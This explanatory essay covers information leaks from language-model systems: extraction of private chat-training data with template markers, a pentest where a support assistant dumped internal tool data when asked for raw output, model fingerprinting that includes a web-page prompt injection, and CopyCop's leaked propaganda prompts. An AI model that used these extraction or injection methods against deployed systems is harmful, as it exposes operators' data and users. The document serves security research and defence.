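The most reliable remedy is to keep the secret away from the model, as OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises for credentials. If a bank's assistant has to check a customer's PIN, for example, the customer can enter it on a separate page, where ordinary software compares it with the stored number and sends the model only the result. The model's replies can then reveal nothing about the PIN except whether it matched.

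Some technical standards already require sensitive information to be handled separately. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services, forbids those services from requesting passwords, API keys or payment credentials through its ordinary forms. Sensitive exchanges must go through a separate web address. Agent Client Protocol, which connects AI agents to programs such as code editors, also forbids agents from putting credentials obtained this way into the model's context.

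An output filter is a poor substitute when the secret is short. A program that blocks every reply containing a two-digit PIN removes that number from all of the model's lists, which produces the missing-digit problem even if the model picks numbers evenly. The absence of a long random code, like the one in the NEVAN tests, from a reply reveals nothing.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their output is about the same whatever the protected value is. If there are only a few possible secrets, a developer could train the model to write every value equally often, including the secret. Nobody yet knows how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, where there is no complete list of possible values. It would be easier to have a separate program generate random numbers. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe an even distribution accurately but can't pick from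 one. A program without access to the secret also can't avoid writing it. Using a separate program would not stop leaks through the length or meaning of the model's other replies.

Decoys are less dependable. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a different word to avoid thinking about the secret. With Llama, readers then detected the real secret no better than chance and the decoy 71% of the time. Accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek and Opus, and Sonnet hardly benefited. Each secret in the experiment always had the same decoy. An adversary who knew the pairs could work back from the decoy to the secret, so an operator would need to choose decoys at random.

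Many assistants cannot avoid private information entirely. An assistant that arranges meetings needs the user's calendar, and one that answers questions about medication may need their health records. The operator can still limit the information the model receives for each task. For a meeting, software can supply only the hours the user is free, without revealing that they spend Tuesday mornings at a clinic.

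## Chat markers and structured output: what the format gives away

The markers in a chat template never vary and contain no private information. But a model learns during training what kind of text usually follows each marker, so someone who gives it only one marker can get it to write that kind of text.

### A conversation as the model receives it

Suppose the shop's customer again asks "Where is my parcel?" *DUET* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, prints the templates of two families of open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. With the markers described in words, each model receives the following:

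| Part | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Marker that opens a message, the word "user", line break | Marker that starts the text, marker that opens a header, the word "user", marker that closes the header, line break |
| The question | Where is my parcel? | Where is my parcel? |
| After the question | Marker that closes the message, line break, marker that opens a message, the word "assistant" | Marker that ends the turn, marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", marker that closes the header |

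The prompt ends where the assistant's message should begin, and the model continues it with an answer because answers came next in the conversations it learned from. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to chat, has not learned to do this. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

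Training can give almost any phrase this kind of effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and trained the model on 10 billion tokens. Afterwards, "Think duck duck goose" worked as an instruction to reason. The effect must come from the text that surrounded the phrase in training, because the words' ordinary meaning can't explain it.

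### Getting a model to write the user's message

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by training it on example conversations, which many keep private even when they release the finished model. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that the released model can generate similar examples. They gave Meta's Llama 3 only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model wrote a message because one normally follows. They then put that message into a complete template and had the model answer it.

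Repeating this gave a different question each time, without any starting examples. Xu and colleagues collected 3 million conversations from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one. Generating the 3 million questions took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and generating the answers took another 50 hours. At the cloud prices they quote, all 4 million conversations would cost roughly $1,460. More than half of the larger model's questions were requests for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and maths.

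Xu and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on 300,000 conversations selected from its chat version's output. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model judges answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, the resulting model won 22.7% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. Meta's own chat version, trained on more than 10 million examples, won 22.9%, and the same base model trained on the UltraChat dataset won 8.3%. On school maths, Xu's model solved 52% of problems, compared with 72% for Meta's chat version.

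These results show that the conversations were useful for training, but not that they were copies of Meta's training examples. The finished assistant wrote the answers, so a model trained on them would pick up the assistant's habits even if every question were new. Meta had not published its examples, so Xu and colleagues could not compare the two sets, and they left open whether the assistant had memorised any of Meta's examples.

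### Comparing the output with real training data

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also published its training data, including 939,344 question-and-answer pairs from the chat stage. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version the markers that open a user's message, generated a million samples and looked for the closest training example to each.

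They used cosine similarity, the same measure of closeness in meaning as in the packet-size attack on encrypted chats. For two texts represented by lists of numbers a and b, each scaled to length 1, it is simply:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Barbero and colleagues counted a sample as memorised above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. They also tried a conventional measure based on spelling:

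similarity = 1 − (edits needed / length of the longer text)

With the usual threshold of 0.9, this measure found almost no memorisation. For example, one generated question asked for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and offered five answers. A training example asked the same question with mostly different wrong answers. The pair scored 0.986 for meaning but only 0.699 for spelling.

Barbero and colleagues estimate that spelling-based measures undercount the extractable data by at least a factor of ten. They plot how closely the samples matched each training example but give no overall figure for the share of the data recovered. A plain-language summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* for the 2026 ICML conference restates the tenfold estimate as a claim that models leak ten times more "than previously believed". The estimate compares two ways of counting, so it does not show whether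 the samples covered 5% of the training set or half of it.

The user marker made a modest difference. The average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892 in 1,000 samples that began with the user marker, compared with 0.857 when only the marker that starts a text was used. Chat markers do not bring out every kind of memorised text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that putting the opening of a memorised passage inside a chat template substantially lowered measured memorisation in every model tested. This fits the idea that the markers steer a model towards chat-like text and away from other text it has learned.

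Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on maths by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its template is mostly a fixed paragraph of ordinary English. Given that paragraph and no question, the model reproduced some training questions word for word, including one about dividing one polynomial by another. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of some training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is surprising because the method does not directly train a model to write questions.

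### Memorised or merely similar

A high similarity score can mean that a model memorised an example or learned to write convincing examples of the same kind. One of Barbero and colleagues' matches scored 0.95, right at the threshold. Emily is 54 inches tall and has a brother in the generated version, but is 55 inches tall and has a sister in the training example. The name and the other numbers match, but a model trained on hundreds of similar problems might write this one without having memorised any of them.

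The arithmetic question is stronger evidence of memorisation because both versions contain the same formatting error. The worked solution shows exponents as ordinary digits, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64". A model working out the answer for itself would be unlikely to make that mistake in the same place. However, the model may have learned the passage earlier in training. Barbero and colleagues found that models were much more likely to memorise chat examples when the earlier training data contained similar ones.

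Researchers who study memorisation usually require a longer and closer match. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the standard as at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, reproduced exactly or nearly so. Barbero and colleagues count rewordings as well, since a reworded problem can be just as useful for training, but their result then depends heavily on how close a rewording must be to count. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* also argues that arbitrary settings in memorisation tests in general can greatly change the reported rate.

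A comparison with text the model has never seen would help. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.5% of passages from its training data. Results on passages too recent to be in that data suggested that about 1.8% would match without any memorisation, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

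Cooper and colleagues' test would suit the chat data too, although they do not discuss Barbero's results. A developer could hold back N examples before training and measure how closely the model's output later matches each one. For any training example, the test gives:

p = (1 + number of held-back examples that match at least as well) / (N + 1)

If 49 of 999 held-back examples scored 0.95 or more, a training example that scored 0.95 would have a p-value of 50/1,000, or 5%. If 600 of them scored that high, the same score would be no evidence of memorisation. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold by eye, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

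It is also unclear why a model would memorise users' messages at all. Developers usually "mask" them in chat training, which means that the model reads the question but gets feedback only on how well it predicts the answer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained this way may be unable to write users' messages reliably. Barbero and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they describe as speculation. For a question Q and answer A, one training step changes the probability of the question by approximately:

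change in log P(Q) ≈ η × [∇ log P(A given Q) · ∇ log P(Q)]

Here η is the size of the step, and each ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that text more likely. If the two directions partly align, training on the answer also makes the question more likely. A simpler explanation would be that similar questions appeared in earlier training data, where developers do not usually mask anything.

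Private details in users' messages may be harder to extract than familiar maths problems. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails containing a four-digit code. When the original email included the code, the model only had to copy it and could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the researchers removed the code from the original but kept it in the expected answer, the model could learn to recall it reliably. However, they tested recall by supplying the rest of the email, not by having the model generate a user's message from a chat marker alone.

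A competitor may not care whether the extracted examples are copies of the training data. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted examples did slightly better on school maths (78% against 74%), but worse on harder maths (17% against 21%) and on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). This performance is enough to threaten a developer's investment in its data, but it does not settle whether the examples were memorised, because newly invented examples of the same kind could be just as useful.

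### What hosted services withhold

Magpie and the OLMo 2 extraction require control over the whole prompt, so that it can end just where a user's message should begin. Anyone running an open model has that control, but customers of a hosted chat service normally don't, because the service adds the markers itself. It puts whatever they type inside a complete user message, then adds the marker for the assistant's reply.

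Barbero and colleagues limit their findings to open models. Attacking a hosted model would require finding ordinary text that the model treats as a marker, which they consider difficult but not necessarily impossible. Keeping the markers secret adds little protection. Ronacher notes in *Better Models* (2026) that Anthropic's exact format is not public, but people have extracted some of its markers and the models occasionally print them.

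Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Cooper describes researchers who fine-tuned ChatGPT and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised before the fine-tuning. They did not need to control the raw prompt, but the fine-tuned model was no longer the one the public used.

### A support assistant that returned raw data

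*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published by the security company Quarkslab in November 2026, describes a pre-release test of a company's customer-support assistant. The testers needed only an ordinary chat window. Their first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. They then specified only the format of the answer, without asking about the assistant, and the second such attempt worked.

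When the system replied with raw data instead of sentences, the reply included the names of its internal agents, the tools it had called and what it had sent to them. It also included internal procedures for support staff, details about those documents and the output of the safety classifier. The replies never revealed the system prompt. El Yadini reproduced the problem in a simpler system for an invented health insurer, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab did not know which model the customer used. The reproduction shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

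The leak was possible because a model that uses tools reads their results as part of its prompt. As Ronacher explains, the model calls a tool by writing text that the software recognises. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.

The shop's delivery tool might return an arrival date, the driver's phone number and a fraud score. An assistant answering in a sentence would probably give only the date, but if it returns the record as raw data, it may copy all three. The request looks harmless because it concerns the customer's own parcel, so a rule against discussing the assistant's internal workings does not cover it. In the Quarkslab case, the system prompt contained that kind of rule, and the software passed the model's reply to the customer unchanged. El Yadini blames this design, not LangChain, the widely used framework the company had used to build the assistant.

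### Standard formats and access to data

A standard format helps an adversary recognise and collect leaked information. Quarkslab's testers identified the software behind an assistant because its replies carried a prefix that LangChain gives to its run identifiers. Regular output is also easy to process automatically, and they needed only a small script to collect the internal documents subject by subject.

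The private information leaked because the model had access to it. A customer's record may reveal a great deal about them through its values, but nothing through field names that appear in every record. If the shop gave its fields random names, the reply would be harder to interpret but would still contain the driver's phone number. The number would be safe if the shop's software removed it before passing the record to the model, even if the format stayed the same.

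The reply did not need to include the classifier's output, which directly shows a user how the filter judged a request. Testers otherwise have to infer that judgment from refusals.

### Filtering the reply

El Yadini recommends filtering the output, which he calls the only fix that holds. For structured replies, ordinary software can do this with a list of permitted fields. The shop's program would pass on only the arrival date and reject any reply that did not fit the expected structure. A list of forbidden fields is riskier, because a developer may add a new internal field and forget to update the list.

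The software has to enforce the structure because models do not always follow it. Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes invented fields when calling the file-editing tool in a program called Pi. Pi checked each call against the expected structure and rejected those with extra fields.

Filters that look for markers can also let a model's reasoning through to the customer if they recognise only one written form of the markers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, says the markers around the model's reasoning remain visible in its output so that other software can separate the reasoning from the answer. During development, different programs expected different written forms of the markers, which repeatedly caused confusion. The report treats the underlying token numbers as the reliable version, so a filter that checks those would avoid the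 problem.

Checking fields does not help when the model puts the same information into a sentence, such as "Your driver's number is" followed by the number. Besides filtering, an operator can keep sensitive data, such as a customer's PIN, from reaching the model. Internal procedures are harder to withhold because the assistant may need them to answer customers correctly. The company could give it a version written for customers, without the staff's notes on exceptions and fraud checks, so that even a complete copy would reveal nothing the company wanted to hide.

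## Stock phrases as identification: which model, and whose

Most language models decline harmful requests, but each tends to do so in its own words. Someone who knows those wordings can often tell which model a product runs on, even if its operator keeps the name secret. The adversary only has to read the replies, whereas Pouryousef and colleagues identified models from encrypted traffic and AP-Test identified guardrails from their mistakes. Stock phrases can also expose an operator. The propaganda network CopyCop published articles that still contained a chatbot's standard remarks and some of the instructions behind them.

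### What the name is worth

An attacker who knows which model a product uses can look up its known weaknesses. If the model is open, the attacker can download a copy, as with an openly available guardrail, and use its internal numbers, which the product doesn't expose, to search for inputs that make it misbehave. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can pay its maker for access and develop the attack there, so the product's operator sees nothing until the attacker uses the finished attack on the product.

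Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, demonstrated this on their own copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web. By asking eight questions, they identified the model behind it as a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They then used a downloaded copy of the model to generate text that makes it obey an instruction placed inside that text. They put the text in a web page, along with an instruction to promote a cryptocurrency. When a user's search brought up the page, the program recommended the currency. This was a single simulated attack, but it needed very little contact with the target.

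Model owners have their own reasons to identify a model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a service that runs on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. The model's owner cannot inspect the service's computers, but can ask the service questions like any other customer.

### Choosing the questions

LLMmap has to work without knowing the system prompt, how random the model's replies are, or whether the product adds documents to the question. A good question therefore gets different replies from different models, but similar replies from one model under different settings. If d is the distance between two replies to a question, Pasquini and colleagues want:

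- a large average d(reply from model A, reply from model B)
- a small average d(reply under settings s, reply from the same model under settings s′)

Refusals help identify a model because makers train their models to decline harmful requests whatever the system prompt, and the wording differs between versions. Questions such as "Is climate change real?" work for similar reasons. When asked the size of its training data, a model usually makes up an answer, but different models make up different ones. A greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish shows which language a model chooses for its reply.

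The researchers collected about 50 questions, some of which ChatGPT wrote, and reduced them to eight with a greedy search. The search tests each question alone and keeps the most accurate, then tests it with each of the remaining 49 and keeps the best pair, and so on up to eight. This takes 372 trials, while checking every possible set of eight would take about 537 million. The search may miss the best set, but it avoids picking eight good questions that all separate the same models. It can also pick a question that is weak by itself but separates two models that the others confuse.

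Three of the final eight questions include text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which reduces the influence of the system prompt. Adding this text to a question about who created the model raised accuracy by 4%, but the text also makes the questions easier for a filter to spot.

### From eight replies to a signature

LLMmap first uses an embedding model to turn each question and each reply into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network then reduces each question and its reply to a single list of 384 numbers, and combines the lists for all eight pairs into one signature of the same length.

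One version of LLMmap uses the signature to choose among 42 known models. Another compares the signature with a database of stored ones and picks the closest. Pasquini and colleagues trained the second version on pairs of examples so that signatures from the same model moved closer together and signatures from different models moved apart. A user can then add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining.

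The researchers trained LLMmap on replies from 42 models, each run under 75 settings. They kept half of their 60 system prompts for testing, so LLMmap could not succeed by recognising prompts from its training data. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with only three. Choosing one of 42 equally likely models takes log₂ 42, or about 5.4 bits, so each of the eight replies has to supply only about 0.7 bits on average.

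The database version was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on. For models that were in the database but not in the training data, the figure was 81%, which is a better guide to practical use because companies keep releasing new models. If a model is missing from the database, the closest signature will belong to a different model. A separate classifier that checked whether a model was missing was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

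### Why the model is hard to hide

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that checks outgoing replies for the name of the model or its maker, and for refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". One version replaced matching replies with a fixed sentence, and the other replaced them with a reply from a randomly chosen model. Both cut LLMmap's accuracy in identifying the model by more than half. The replies from random models worked better because they pointed towards the wrong model, while the fixed sentence only removed identifying information.

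If every product uses the same fixed sentence, that sentence gives no information about which model is running. But it covers only the replies that the filter catches. When the researchers replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other kinds, accuracy returned to about its original level. They also tried sets of 30 everyday requests picked at random, such as recommending a film or naming two countries that play in the World Cup. Each request gave less information, but accuracy still reached 90% after enough of them. A filter is unlikely to distinguish such requests from ordinary use.

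The researchers conclude that no practical defence is likely to hide a model's identity completely while keeping the model useful. They contrast language models with operating systems, which attackers can identify from small details of network traffic, such as the order of certain flags. Makers of operating systems could standardise those details without changing anything their customers care about, whereas a language model's wording is a large part of what customers pay for. An operator could have a second model reword every reply, but the second model's wording would have recognisable patterns too.

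This argument depends on the attacker having time to ask many questions and collect training data for them. Eight questions may not be enough against some products.

### Newer models and stricter products

LLMmap did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 12 models, most of them newer than those in the original study, with 18 system prompts each. It picked the correct model from 27 candidates 36.6% of the time when its reference signatures came from one general system prompt. It was right 57.4% of the time with only 12 candidates and reference signatures from many system prompts. ZeroPrint, a method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), scored 48.1% and 78.2% in the same two tests.

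Guessing would have been right 4% to 8% of the time, so the replies still revealed a lot about the model. The system prompts and reference data also differed, so the lower scores don't show that newer models are harder to tell apart.

Filters caused a more basic problem. For each of the 18 assistants, Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight questions through a filter that blocks anything outside the assistant's subject. It stopped 133 of the 144 queries. A separate filter that detects attempts to bypass safety rules flagged four of the eight questions.

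AdaptPrint avoids these filters with questions about the assistant's own subject, such as asking a shopping assistant how to choose between two products. It then gives each candidate model three tasks: answering the same question, continuing the assistant's reply from partway through, and answering a follow-up question about it. The candidate whose text most resembles the assistant's is the most likely match. The method relies on models being good at predicting their own writing. In a preliminary experiment with four small open models, each generally gave the highest probability to replies it had written.

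Half of AdaptPrint's similarity score measures closeness in meaning. The other half measures shared wording:

shared wording = word sequences found in both replies / word sequences found in either reply

If each reply contains 100 different sequences and 40 of them appear in both, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. Long replies tend to score lower because the extra text increases the denominator. AdaptPrint often failed to recognise Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which produces long replies. A formula that ignored the extra text identified MiMo-V2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but lowered accuracy across all the models to 32.4%.

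With the original formula and three starting questions, AdaptPrint chose the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time and put it in the top three 90.3% of the time. With one starting question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time. The three questions cost about four cents for each assistant, and the subject filter blocked only 3 of the 54 questions Li and colleagues generated.

The 27 candidates included no Claude models and nothing from OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-6 series, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Many were small and cheap, though ordinary products often use such models. Li and colleagues tried one live service, a programming chatbot that openly used GPT-4o mini, and correctly identified the model. A product that sends different questions to different models could defeat the method, because AdaptPrint assumes that one model wrote all the replies.

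The numbers a model picks may also help identify it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always chose 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) proposes fingerprinting models from the sequences of integers they write.

### Asking the model its name

A model's stated name is weak evidence of its identity, because models learn what to call themselves from text. If that text includes another model's replies, the model can learn to use the other model's name. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker. OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B as a DeepMind model. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. The problem persisted in the JustAsk experiments of 2026, where 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer.

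The operator can also choose the assistant's name. An online shop may tell its assistant to introduce itself as "Max", and could also tell it to use the name of a rival company's model.

A model's wrong answer about its identity can still help identify it if the answer is consistent. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly called themselves Phi, so the mistake helps tell these closely related models apart. LLMmap uses such answers whether or not they are true. "Who created you?" worked better than "What's your name?" because system prompts affected the answer less.

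### Instructions left in published articles

A signature indicates which model a product probably uses, and LLMmap and AdaptPrint both have to query the product to get one. A phrase from a model's reply left in a published article can reveal what someone asked the model to do, and any reader can find it.

CopyCop was a network of twelve websites, most of them posing as American, British or French news outlets. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the network was very likely run from Russia. When the company's research team, Insikt Group, began investigating in March 2024, the sites had already published more than 19,000 articles. The operators took stories from real news organisations and had a language model translate them or rewrite them with a political slant.

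The researchers first recognised that a model was involved from phrases such as "an AI language model", in paragraphs apparently copied straight from a chatbot. On one British-themed site, they found more than 90 articles that included the prompt itself, which asked for a conservative stance against "the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favour of working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde, so they inferred that the operators probably used a separate prompt for each source.

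Other leftovers came from the model's reply. A story taken from the Russian newspaper Gazeta ended with a note that its summary was in a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". Another article listed the people and groups it portrayed favourably, including Donald Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr and Russia, and those it portrayed unfavourably, including Joe Biden, the Democrats and large drug companies.

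These leftover instructions are much better evidence of intent than the slant of the articles. A hostile article about Macron might express its author's honest opinion, but an instruction to rewrite someone else's report to be hostile to him shows that the operators asked for the slant. One leftover instruction can also explain the slant of many articles that don't contain it, if the operators used the same prompt for everything from that source.

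The leftover text did not show who had typed the instructions. To connect the sites to each other and to Russia, Recorded Future relied on shared security certificates, a server in Russia and a visitor-counting tool that gave the sites consecutive numbers. It also used image filenames, some of which contained Russian headlines that the researchers traced to the original Gazeta articles.

About one article in 200 contained the leaked Macron instruction. If mistakes happened independently at that rate, the chance of publishing 1,000 articles without one would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. These mistakes were not independent, since one prompt on one site accounted for all of them, so a network could publish more articles without a mistake than this calculation suggests. But the CopyCop sites seemed to publish automatically every hour, and evidently nobody read every article first.

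### Whether operators now remove the traces

CopyCop changed its methods soon after the first report came out on 9 May 2024. It registered 120 new websites, nearly all between 10 and 12 May, mostly moved to American servers, and stopped using the visitor-counting tool on the new sites. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) also found fewer traces of AI in the text, and interpreted this as an attempt to hide the use of AI.

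The new sites still repeated themselves in less obvious ways. The researchers counted every four-word sequence in the profiles of 1,041 invented journalists, and phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist" and "with years of experience" appeared repeatedly. Most sites had exactly ten journalists. More than 250 articles on 58 sites had "Special Report" and a two-digit number in the headline, and reports of the same event had different numbers. Recorded Future thought this was probably another leftover from the model.

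An operator can remove the phrase "an AI language model" with a simple text search, but the profiles are harder to clean up. None looks suspicious alone, and an investigator sees the pattern only by comparing hundreds. The repeated phrases suggest a common origin, although people filling in a template could produce much the same pattern without AI.

Articles containing obvious leftover model text were still appearing in 2025. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) reports that CopyCop had created at least 300 websites that year by September. One article, about a supposed Russian plan to attack Ukraine, ended with "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Another included the model's reply to a request for an article in JSON, a structured data format, which suggests software was meant to process the result.

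The network had probably stopped using commercial AI services by then. The researchers found evidence that it ran Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, in versions that other people had altered to remove refusals. This switch would prevent an AI company from seeing the prompts, but it may have made mistakes in the articles more common. Recorded Future points out that such alterations can make a model follow instructions less consistently, and the leftovers suggest that the operators had trouble getting valid JSON.

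CopyCop therefore seems to have reduced the traces without reliably removing them. Its record is weak evidence of how other operators behave, because careless operators are the easiest to find. A network that searched every article for a short list of phrases before publishing could be much larger and never appear in reports like these.

### False matches

Shared phrases can lead an investigator to the wrong model. Developers often build a new model by training an existing one further, or by training on another company's output, and the new model can inherit habits either way. LLMmap scored lowest on Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, another company's modified version.

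Further training can also hide a model's origin. Pasquini and colleagues compared five altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. A medical version moved furthest from the original's signature, partly because it now named OpenAI as its developer. It still declined harmful requests, but in a different style. The version altered to answer harmful requests stayed closest, because it behaved much like the original on everything else. AdaptPrint correctly traced two altered versions of the same model in 8 of 12 tests, with each version tested under six settings.

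The leftover phrases in CopyCop's articles cannot identify a model with much confidence either. An open model trained on ChatGPT's replies may call itself an AI language model in the same words. In 2025, the researchers tried to narrow down the model using an article that gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as January 2023. Their closest match had a cutoff of March 2023, and they acknowledged that the cutoff date in a model's output is often slightly wrong. In their report, they also called the base model Llama 3.1, although the names of both candidate models refer to Llama 3.

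Better evidence came from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, according to Recorded Future. At a public meeting in January 2025 he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, and a later television interview showed one of his scripts, which used software for running models locally. Dougan has denied that the sites identified in early 2024 were part of a Russian influence operation.

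A method can also look more reliable than it is if researchers test it only on the models they used to design it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that compares how many tokens two services count in the same prompts. The test was perfect during development, but on models held back for a final check, it could be applied to only half of the cases and found only half of the related pairs among those. Matching counts show that two services divide and package text in the same way, but they do not prove that the models belong to the same family.

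As in the packet-size attacks, even a small error rate matters when real targets are rare. If 10 services out of 1,000 use a model without permission, a test that detects 8 of them but wrongly matches 2% of the rest gives the owner 28 matches, 20 of them wrong. AdaptPrint can reduce such errors by answering only when the best candidate is clearly ahead of the next one, but it then misses more real matches.

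A model's owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a stock phrase before release. In a method called instructional fingerprinting, the owner trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, and can later send that prompt to a suspected copy. An unrelated model may well share an ordinary apology, but it is unlikely to produce the same arbitrary phrase in reply to the secret prompt.
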